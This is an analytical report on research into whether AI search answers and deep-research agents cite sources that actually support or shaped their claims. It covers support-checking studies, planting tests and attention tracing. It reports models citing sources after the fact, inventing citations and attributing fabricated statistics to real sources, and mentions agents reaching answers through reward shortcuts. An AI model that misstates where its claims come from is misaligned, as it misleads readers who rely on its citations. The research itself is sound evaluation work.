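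Nobody has run both checkers on the same overviews, so the contribution of each difference is unknown. The health results show how large the combined effect can be. Xu's group found support for 94.8% of claims in 74 health overviews. Agnoli's group collected 3,474 usable overviews in September 2026, using questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. Oumi's public checker found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Correcting for the checker's strictness raised this to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

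Agnoli's group attributes the gap to their harder questions and the different checker. Their questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, but the main results barely changed when they kept only the shorter, single-turn questions. Their rate also leaves out the 20.8% of all statements that made a factual claim without a citation.

### What could have lowered support

Parametric knowledge is the obvious candidate explanation, because a model that knows more can answer more questions and add more details that its pages don't contain. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, which tests what a model knows without documents, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This fits Oumi's result, but AI Overviews probably ran on a smaller Gemini 3 model, and a model that knows a fact may still take it from the page. In the experiment by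 Abbas and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model usually followed the passage even when it had the right number in memory.

Agnoli's group found that the accuracy of the health overviews had no relation to how well their sources supported them (a correlation of 0.01), and that 320 overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be another hint that Gemini was answering mostly from its weights. But 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for omissions, which reveal little about whether the sources support the facts that were included. The researchers also list other explanations, including poor pages and citations that Google's system adds after writing the answer.

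Support could also have fallen because the overviews got longer. Suppose sources support 80% of claims in both rounds. An overview with two claims then has a 64% chance of full support, and one with three has a 51% chance. One extra claim per overview would produce nearly the whole drop Oumi found, with no change in how the model uses its sources. Oumi could test this by comparing claims per overview in the two rounds, but Webb gives claim counts only for Gemini 3.

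Alternatively, Gemini 3 may have read more than it linked to. Webb acknowledges that Google doesn't disclose what text the model receives, which could include the rest of a linked page or pages with no link. Checking the old claims against the full linked pages would test whether the rest of those pages supported them. If most of the fall in support disappeared, the newer model would only be pointing to narrower passages. Outsiders can't run the same check on unlinked pages, because Google doesn't list them.

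The parametric explanation, that the models wrote the unsupported claims from memory, is the hardest to test. Researchers could ask both Gemini models the same questions with search turned off. If the models made the same claims, that would show they could have written them without the pages. Showing that they actually did so would require altering the passages, as Abbas's group did, and outsiders can't do that because they don't control what Google feeds its model.

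## Research agents that write cited reports

A patient reader could check all of a short AI Overview, but a deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with far more links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an average of 113 web addresses per query from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent and 41 from OpenAI's. Hardly anyone will open 113 links, so researchers have written software to open them.

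The main example is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. It had 14 models write research reports, then compared the reports' claims with the cited pages.

### From a report to a list of checks

The agents write in Markdown, a plain-text format in which software can recognise headings, lists and links. A parser removes code blocks, arranges the rest as a tree and collects the citations, which can be bracketed numbers, footnotes or ordinary links. This step doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same result every time.

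The parser then splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. If a sentence has no citation, the parser gives it the next citation in the same passage. A single link at the end of a paragraph therefore becomes the citation for all the uncited sentences before it.

Other software fetches each cited page, and every pair of sentence and page goes through three checks.

1. *Does the link work?* The pair passes if the page returns readable content. It fails if the page is missing, blocks the software or takes too long to load.
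2. *Is the page on the topic?* A model judge reads the sentence and the page and decides whether they concern the same subject.
3. *Does the page support the claim?* A model judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair passes if they are supported by the page or consistent with it, and fails if the page contradicts them, if they are absent, or if the judge is uncertain.

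The third check is a test of citation correctness. None of the three tests whether the page influenced the sentence.

### Working links and unsupported claims

The table gives the results for nine of the 14 models. The first column of figures is the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
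|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
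| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, and for all 11 closed models, at least 80% were on topic. Support ranged from 24.4% to 76.8%. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the last two columns is 46 points. A reader who skimmed one of its linked pages would find the right subject and might well stop without checking whether the page supported the claim.

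The sample is probably smaller than the 130 queries Onweller's group describe, which come from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a collection of demanding research tasks, and BrowseComp, a benchmark for browsing agents. All the success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, and several can't come from 130 queries. Pixtral Large, for example, succeeded on 16.7%, which is 5 out of 30, whereas the nearest possible figures for 130 are 16.2% and 16.9%. If each model had 30 queries, Pixtral Large's perfect score for working links comes from five reports. Gaps of a few points between the stronger models wouldn't mean much either, since claims in one report often share sources and mistakes.

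### Choices that could lower the scores

Onweller's group cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the topic check. It's unclear whether they did the same for the support check. They don't mention a cut when describing the support check, but their pseudocode passes the same stored page content to both judges, so they may have cut the pages before passing them to either judge.

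If it did, many supported claims would have failed. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that the best-matching paragraph is a median of 36% of the way down a cited page. On a 14,000-character page, that is about 5,000 characters in, so a cut at 5,000 would remove the best paragraph about half the time. It would do so more often in long reports and scientific papers.

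It is easy to miss that a citation was checked against only part of its source. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the scoring script cut cited passages to 1,500 characters, which the first version of the paper didn't disclose. The cut affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system and none of the 241 from its competitor, so the researchers had to score the claims again. Access to the full text can make checks more reliable. In *PaperAsk* (2025), models asked to verify claims about papers failed 12% to 18% of the time through their web interfaces, where they tended to read the abstract first, but only 1% to 3% of the time when they received the whole paper.

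Counting "uncertain" as a failure lowers the scores too. The judge may return "uncertain" when a page gives a figure in a chart or supports half of a sentence, and the pair then scores zero, as it would if the page contradicted the claim. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) labels contradicted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence, which at least shows how many are wrong. Onweller's group calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it or how often it returned "uncertain".

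The rule for uncited sentences has a similar effect. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences, on a new tram line's length, passenger numbers and cost, and only the last links to the city budget. The parser treats the budget as the source for all three. If the budget gives only the cost, the agent scores one out of three. The agent is at fault for leaving two sentences unsourced, but it probably wasn't citing the budget for passenger numbers. If the budget does support all three sentences, the two uncited ones pass as well.

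Another problem, which Onweller's group don't discuss, is that they judge each pair separately, so two pages that support a sentence only in combination both fail. Their test would probably reject both citations in the earlier sentence about Bonn and Berlin, which ALCE accepted because it judges a sentence's cited passages together.

Fetching the pages again also means that the judge may read a different version from the one the agent read. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided this by using pages saved in the logs of three open-source research systems. Among the sentences that needed a citation, recall was still only 58.7% for the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and 28.5% and 7.1% for the other two, so changed pages can't be the main reason that research reports score badly. These figures include sentences with no citation at all. In a separate run, AI-Q's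 citation *precision* was 87.6%, well above any of Onweller's support scores, which suggests that its citations were mostly good but too many sentences lacked the ones they needed.

### More searching, less support

Onweller's group also varied the maximum number of tool calls two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
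|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6, but at every depth at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model still finds suitable pages but has so many in its context that it mixes up which page contained which fact.

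The published figures don't include the number of queries or citations at each depth. Opus 4.6's first and last percentages could come from counts as small as 4 out of 5 and 11 out of 19, a difference chance could easily produce. But its almost steady decline over seven depths makes a real effect more likely. The three percentages in GPT-5.4's last row can't all come from fewer than 120 pairs, so its fall is too large to dismiss as chance unless those pairs come from only a few reports.

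The results also don't fit well with the main comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% there, which is higher than its score at any depth except 2 calls. Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, which is lower than its score at any depth. Apparently, the choice of queries or chance can move these scores by several points.

Even if the decline is real, overload is only one possible explanation. An agent limited to two calls has little to report, so it probably writes a few simple claims from a page or two. With 150 calls, it can write sentences that combine several pages, and the test fails those sentences even when the pages support them together. It may also cite longer and more specialised documents, which would lose more relevant text when cut to 5,000 characters. Rerunning the test with each sentence judged against the full text of all its cited pages would separate these effects from overload.

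The writing model may also see less of each page when there are more pages. Chaganti (2026) tested the effect of this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58%. Most of the gain came by 800 characters, so the result may not extend to large models that read whole pages. Hirsch's group found something similar in AI-Q, where one agent normally writes the report from other agents' notes. Replacing the notes with extracts from the sources raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7% without significantly changing report quality, though the gain in recall is not much larger than its margin of error.

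Agents may still benefit from searching more. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of practical research tasks, found that systems that took more steps tended to write better reports overall, with a correlation of 0.76 across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. The extra steps may not have caused the improvement, since these are different models. An agent that reads more could also give a more complete answer but lose track of where each part came from.

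### DeepTRACE and the source that should have been cited

When a citation fails in Onweller's test, the score doesn't show whether the agent had a better source available. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists, including sources the statement doesn't cite. It uses two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The *citation matrix* marks which sources each statement cites, and the *factual support matrix* marks which sources support it, according to a model judge that reads each source's full text.

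The following table combines the two grids for an invented answer with four statements and three sources.

| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cited, supports | | Supports |
| B | Cited | Supports | |
| C | | | Cited |
| D | | Cited, supports | Supports |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. If an answer has four citations and two of the sources support their statements, its accuracy is 50%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all supporting links that the answer cites. If there are five supporting links and the answer cites two, its thoroughness is 40%.

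Onweller's test would fail the citations for both B and C, but the grid shows that they are different mistakes. Source 2 supports statement B, but the agent linked to source 1 instead, which is a failure of source ownership. No listed source supports statement C.

DeepTRACE has six other measures. Three concern the list of sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports (here one in four), and the share of sources needed to support every statement that can be supported (here two of the three). The other three concern the text: how much of it is relevant to the question, whether it gives only one side of a debate question, and whether it does so with complete confidence.

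For DeepTRACE, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search tools and research agents in August 2025. The research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5, close to the range Onweller's group found for closed models. DeepTRACE's judge had the full text of the pages, so the 5,000-character cut in Onweller's study probably isn't the main cause of the low scores there. But the two studies tested different systems, and DeepTRACE left out the roughly 15% of pages its software couldn't fetch.

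Its results don't suggest that deeper research always makes citations worse. GPT-5's accuracy was 31.4% in ordinary search mode and 79.1% in deep research mode. In the paper's later version, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues also give figures for other companies' quicker tools. The deep mode was more accurate for Perplexity (58.0% against 49.0%) and You.com (72.3% against 68.3%), and slightly less accurate for Microsoft's Copilot. The two modes may differ in much more than how much they search. The same version adds another You.com agent, ARI, which listed an average of 199 sources. Its thoroughness was 96.8% and its accuracy only 39.3%, as one would expect from an agent that cites almost everything that might be relevant.

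Some of the other figures look wrong. The later version reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research agent had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. For GPT-5's research agent and for ARI, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, although nothing in the definitions requires this. The judge is also imperfect, since its decisions on support correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 tasks. The accuracy figures are a useful rough guide, but the unsupported rates need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

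### Invented, misdirected and overstated citations

A low support score doesn't distinguish between errors that need different corrections. An *invented* citation points to a source that doesn't exist. A *misdirected* citation points to a real source, but the wrong one for the claim. An *overstated* citation points to an appropriate source, but the claim goes beyond what the source supports.

Jeong (2026) separated the first kind from the other two in *OpenBioRQ*, a set of 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions that agents try to answer by searching medical databases. Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three open models. The citations were PubMed article numbers and clinical trial registration numbers, which are easier to verify than web addresses. Only about 35 (0.7%) didn't exist. A model judge decided that 15.9% of the rest did not support the claims they were cited for.

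Most of the invented citations came from one model, GLM-5.1, which supplied trial numbers "based on training knowledge" when the registry had no such trials. Jeong's first attempt at this simple check counted records as missing when the databases had only temporarily refused the requests, which inflated the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

Invented web addresses seem to be more common. Rao's group looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. This method also counts real pages that the archive never saved. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented, depending on the model. The rate was 10.7% for two research agents together and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from Gemini's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.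 All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Software can find broken links without understanding the text. When Rao's group gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, broken links fell below 1%.

Invented references to papers can look convincing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and describes one that credits real researchers with a paper they never wrote.

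Checking that a source exists won't catch a misdirected citation. In one of Jeong's examples, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed number it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Fixing the error means changing the link and keeping the sentence. Agents make a similar mistake when they report numbers from their own experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced 47 of 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by AI agents to real values in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic.

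When a sentence claims more than its source supports, the sentence needs to change. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a published paper that cites researchers as recommending a certain number of focus groups, when they had only carried out a statistical study. A reader who opened that source would find the right topic and probably the right number. Hirsch's group found a more blatant version of this error in TrajectoryKit, the weakest of their three systems, which repeatedly attributed exact but fabricated statistics to its sources.

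Existing scores don't separate citations to the wrong paper from citations that overstate the right one. Jeong labels all 15.9% "wrong-paper", but the judge was asked only whether the cited paper supported the claim, so some of these citations may point to the right paper but exaggerate its findings. Whether partial support counts affects scores even more. The judge found full support for 37.4% of the real citations and partial support for 46.7%, so they would score 37% if only full support counted and 84% if partial support did too. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of Onweller's 14 models.

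Model judges can find clear examples of both kinds. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers planted errors in a paper, such as citing work on a different technique for a sentence about robust loss functions, and extending a result from one dataset to two. The system's checkers caught every planted error in three repetitions, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. Natural errors are less clear-cut. When Jeong had a second model judge the same biomedical citations, the share judged unsupported fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. In a small check, human reviewers without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did.

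## Testing whether the cited source was the one used

A judge that reads a cited page can tell whether the page supports a sentence, but not whether the model used the page to write it. To find that out, researchers have to change what the model reads and run it again. Abbas and colleagues changed a number in the passages and looked at the answer. In an earlier test, Wallat and colleagues left the facts in the passages unchanged and looked at the citation.

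### Planting words in another passage

In this planting test, a model first answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them. The researchers then copy a phrase from the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase, and run the model again. The original source is still in the context, and the copied phrase adds no evidence. If the model now cites the doctored passage, it apparently chose its citation by matching words.

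Wallat's group ran the test in 2024 on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The pasted phrases were only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". Command R+ cited the doctored passage 57% of the time when it had earlier marked that passage as relevant without citing it, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random.

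The "up to 57% of the citations" in the abstract is the rate for one kind of doctored passage, though it is easy to misread as a share of the model's ordinary citations. It also seems to exclude the runs in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase, which were 30% to 37% of the total. The 12% for random passages, for example, is 116 out of 936, although there were 1,344 such runs. If the 57% was calculated the same way, the model cited the doctored passage in 36% to 40% of all runs of that kind. Command R+ can also attach several documents to one phrase, so it could cite the doctored passage without dropping the original.

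*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. The prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so the model can cite the doctored passage only in place of the original source.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, a model is asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It answers that Heath Ledger does and cites passage 1, from an article about Ledger, which states that he played the Joker in the 2008 film. Passage 4 summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan paste four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of passage 4, the model gives the same answer but cites passage 4.

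This result may be less damning than it looks. Passage 4 already mentions Batman and the Joker, and the pasted words add the actor's name, so the passage now contains something close to the claim. The prompt restricts the model to answering from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing passage 4 could count as following that instruction. They haven't checked by hand how many of their cases fit this explanation. Passage 4 is still a poor choice of citation, since passage 1 states the whole fact.

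A moved citation therefore shows that a few matching words can outweigh better evidence, but not that the model post-rationalized its first citation, to the article about Ledger.

### The control without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan planted words in three kinds of passage:

- a *relevant but uncited* passage, which the search returned but the answer didn't cite
- a passage *cited elsewhere*, for a different sentence of the same answer
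- a *foreign* passage, taken from another question and swapped in for an uncited one.

A model might cite any of these without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each run with a control run, which used the same passages minus the planted words, and calculated

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them.

"Attributable" here means caused by the planting. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original context. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. Foreign passages required an actual control run, in which models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

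The control, a run without the planted words, matters most when the answer already cites the doctored passage elsewhere. Suppose an answer's first sentence cites passage 1 and its second cites passage 3, and the researchers paste words from the first sentence into passage 3. If they count any citation of passage 3 in the new answer, they will usually find one, because the second sentence still relies on it. By this count, the Qwen model cited the doctored passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the planted words, it always cited the passage, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer already cited. The attributable rate, which is the first figure minus the second, was therefore between −10 and −21 points, presumably because the extra words sometimes changed the answer enough to remove the old citation.

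They avoided this problem in their main results by counting only the sentence that supplied the words. Their program finds the sentence in the new answer that shares the most words with the original and checks which passage that sentence cites. With this method, the attributable rate for passages cited elsewhere was 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

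It isn't clear whether the same artefact affects the 55% that Wallat's group found for this kind of passage. They looked for the original phrase in the new answer but didn't run a control. A control would probably have changed little if they also required the citation to be attached to that phrase.

### Agents trained to give right answers

The main results are for relevant but uncited passages, the situation closest to ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan tested the Qwen model and three search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. During training, a program rewarded each agent when its final answer matched a reference answer, and also rewarded R-Search for steps of its search. The table shows how often the citation moved to the doctored passage.

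| Dataset | Qwen base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results on the three Wikipedia datasets (all but RAGTruth) as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the combined count is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. More importantly, this is the share of citations that pasting four words could move. The share that was unfaithful before the pasting could be higher or lower, since the model may also have matched words when it chose the citations that didn't move. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia articles, so no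 single dataset gives a general rate for a model.

Training models to answer correctly made little difference. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch are within 4.3 points of the base model's, some higher and some lower, and none of these differences is statistically significant. R-Search has a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference is significant only on RAGTruth, where it is 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

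The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which is half the base model's rate of moved citations on Natural Questions. The result rules out a large improvement, but training could have removed a quarter of the moved citations there without the experiment detecting it.

The result also comes from an unusual setting for these agents. Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave all four models the same five passages, so that any difference would come from how the models cite, not what they find. An agent that would normally search again may instead give up. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, and if it skipped the questions that are hardest to cite, its rate looks better than it should. The study did not include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so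 R-Search's higher rates could come from its data. All four models have 7 billion parameters, and the planted text was always four words at the end of a passage. Nobody has published the same controlled test on a leading model of late 2026.

Qwen's lower rates don't show that it cites more faithfully than Command R+. On Natural Questions, Qwen's rate was 14% and Command R+'s was 57%, partly because Qwen could give only one citation per sentence and because Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, including those in which the phrase disappeared.

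### Why a few words might be enough

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for a citation mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed how likely the model was to start a citation rather than end the sentence.

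In one example, the model is asked for the capital of Uganda and given a document stating that it is Kampala. The word "Uganda" appears in both the question and the document, and the model's internal state at that word in the question strongly affected whether it cited the document. Copying that state alone from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both. The state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers expected. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

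Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model's citations depend largely on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain why pasting "Heath Ledger" into a passage about the Joker works so well. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Matching names was also a good strategy on their data, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document about Uganda's rivers would be a better test of whether the model relies on anything else. The finding comes from one small model and very short documents.

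### Removing one source at a time

A more direct way to measure a source's influence is to remove it and see what changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions from ten retrieved documents. Their software removes one document, generates a new answer and gives the document an influence score:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations.

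Both changes range from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median of the ten scores.

The paper illustrates a "citation-influence gap" with the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited the two right documents. But according to the influence scores, only one of those documents influenced the answer, as did seven the model hadn't cited. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more confident in its answer.

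The example is weaker than it looks because the ten influence scores averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1. Even if the other nine documents all scored 1, the cited document must have scored about 0.7, so removing it also changed a large part of the output. It was labeled weak only because the others scored higher. Removing almost any document changed nearly all of the text, which looks more like unstable wording than ten influential documents. A control like Khan and Bhuyan's would help here too, such as removing a document unrelated to the question.

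This single example is also the only evidence for the gap. Testing ten documents by removing them takes 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi did not remove documents when they evaluated all 7,405 questions. In that evaluation they measured 53.5% accuracy and a citation score of 71.6%, but not how much the documents influenced the answers.

A low score doesn't prove that a document had no influence either. Suppose the model gives a word a 90% probability with the document and 60% without it. The model writes the same word both times, so the score is zero, even though the document made that word much more likely.

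### Copies that hide each other

When two sources state the same fact, removing one source at a time makes it seem that neither matters. The same problem affects CiteVQA's labels.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question about a long document also appears outside the evidence listed for that question. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34, but the benchmark lists only the first chart as evidence. In one set of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% had a required fact repeated outside the listed evidence. The rate was 54% for financial reports, which repeat figures across statements and summaries.

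The group then took questions that the models had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in more than one place. They hid either the listed evidence or every known copy of it. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Listed evidence covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

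For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering only one copy of the fact would suggest that the model didn't need to get it from the document, but covering every copy shows that it did. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, and the pages always included a duplicate of the fact, but the gaps are too large to be noise.

Covering every copy of a fact shows that the model needed it from somewhere in the document but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model read. The test by Abbas and colleagues has the same limitation. They replaced a number throughout the passages, including their titles, so no unchanged copy could hide the model's reliance on another, but the test can't establish whether the citation names the right copy.

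Researchers can also divide the credit among sources using the *Shapley value*, from game theory. A source's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when the sources are added one by one in random order. If either of two copies is enough to answer the question, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each has a value of one half. Removing the copies one at a time would give both a score of zero.

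*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an exact calculation requires running the model on every possible subset of the documents. That is 1,024 subsets for ten documents and over a million for twenty, so an exact calculation isn't feasible for a research agent that reads a hundred pages. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the sources of a search answer, but the model that does the scoring may not be the one that wrote the answer. In that case, the credit reflects how useful each source is for the answer, not how much it influenced the model that wrote it.

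### Reading attention while the model writes

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, avoid the extra runs by recording the model's *attention* as it writes. For each new token, parts of the model called attention heads distribute a total weight of 1 over the earlier text, which determines how much information they take from each position. OmniTrace averages these weights over the heads in the last third of the model's layers. For each sentence, it adds up the weight on each source:

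score of a source = sum, over the sentence's tokens, of the attention on that source.

If a sentence has three tokens that place weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on a passage, the passage scores 0.6. OmniTrace labels a source as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average for the other sources of the same type. Sources can be text passages, images, or one-second pieces of audio or video.

High attention doesn't guarantee influence, so Yan's group checked the scores by hiding the top-ranked sources and measuring how much less probable the original answer became. They compared this drop with the drop from hiding random sources. They also compared OmniTrace, which needs no extra runs, with a method that finds influential sources by removing them one at a time, which took 16 to 41 extra runs per question. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they used to develop OmniTrace, hiding OmniTrace's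 choices had 96% of the effect of hiding the removal method's choices for video, 77% for audio and 95% for documents.

They also asked this model to cite its own sources. For audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace selected had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the parts the model cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no clear difference for video. Of the 120 audio responses that gave a time span, 32 copied the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so the request changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe.

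OmniTrace works less well on some other models. When MiniCPM-o 4.5 worked from documents, the sources OmniTrace selected had only about a quarter of the effect of those found by removal, and less effect than the quotes the model itself cited. Yan and colleagues largely fixed this by learning a separate weight for each attention head, but that requires many removal runs in advance for each new model. The basic version also favours large sources, because an image with hundreds of tokens can collect more attention than a short passage.

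Copies are less of a problem for attention-based scores, since a model can attend to two copies at once and both will receive a score. But Yan's group tested the scores by hiding sources, and that test is weak when the remaining sources repeat the hidden information. They found only small effects for video, where neighbouring seconds look alike. OmniTrace also needs access to a model's internal weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial agents.

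### Does influence matter if the source supports the sentence?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which points to a source that supports the claim, from *contributive* attribution, which points to a source that helped produce it. Many people who build citation systems want only corroborative attribution.

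A reader usually wants to know whether a sentence is true, and a page that supports it is evidence of that even if the model didn't use the page to write it. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and then finds a book to cite for it has done nothing wrong.

Some systems even move citations after the answer is finished. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker for scientific summaries. In one case, a sentence stated that certain attacks help identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage mentioned only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. The checker found another passage that did support the sentence and moved the citation there, leaving the sentence unchanged. A reader who opens the link is better off, even though nothing suggests that the model used the new passage. (Despite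 its title, the paper is about what this report calls citation correctness.)

Wallat and colleagues reply that a citation also tells the reader how the model reached its answer, and that a post-rationalized one misstates this.

A careful historian who remembers a date and then finds a different one in the book will correct it, but a model that post-rationalizes looks for a passage that agrees with its memory. If four of five passages contradict that memory and one agrees, the model can cite the one that agrees, and the citation will pass any test of whether the passage supports the claim. The reader will see a confirmed fact, even though most of the evidence contradicts it.

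That is a serious problem, but a checker could also address it without measuring influence, by reporting the passages that disagree with the sentence. This would help the reader whether the model wrote from memory or from the one agreeing passage. Measuring influence is more useful when someone needs to find every answer that depended on a source that later turned out to be wrong.

The planting test is of limited help in this dispute, which is about citations whose source supports the sentence but didn't influence it. The cartoon summary is a bad source for Heath Ledger's role on either view, because its only support is the four words the researchers pasted in.

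### Rewarding models for good citations

If rewards for right answers don't improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the answer lets search agents reach it through shortcuts or invented facts. It adds rewards for covering the reasoning steps, backing them with cited facts and connecting the evidence to the answer.

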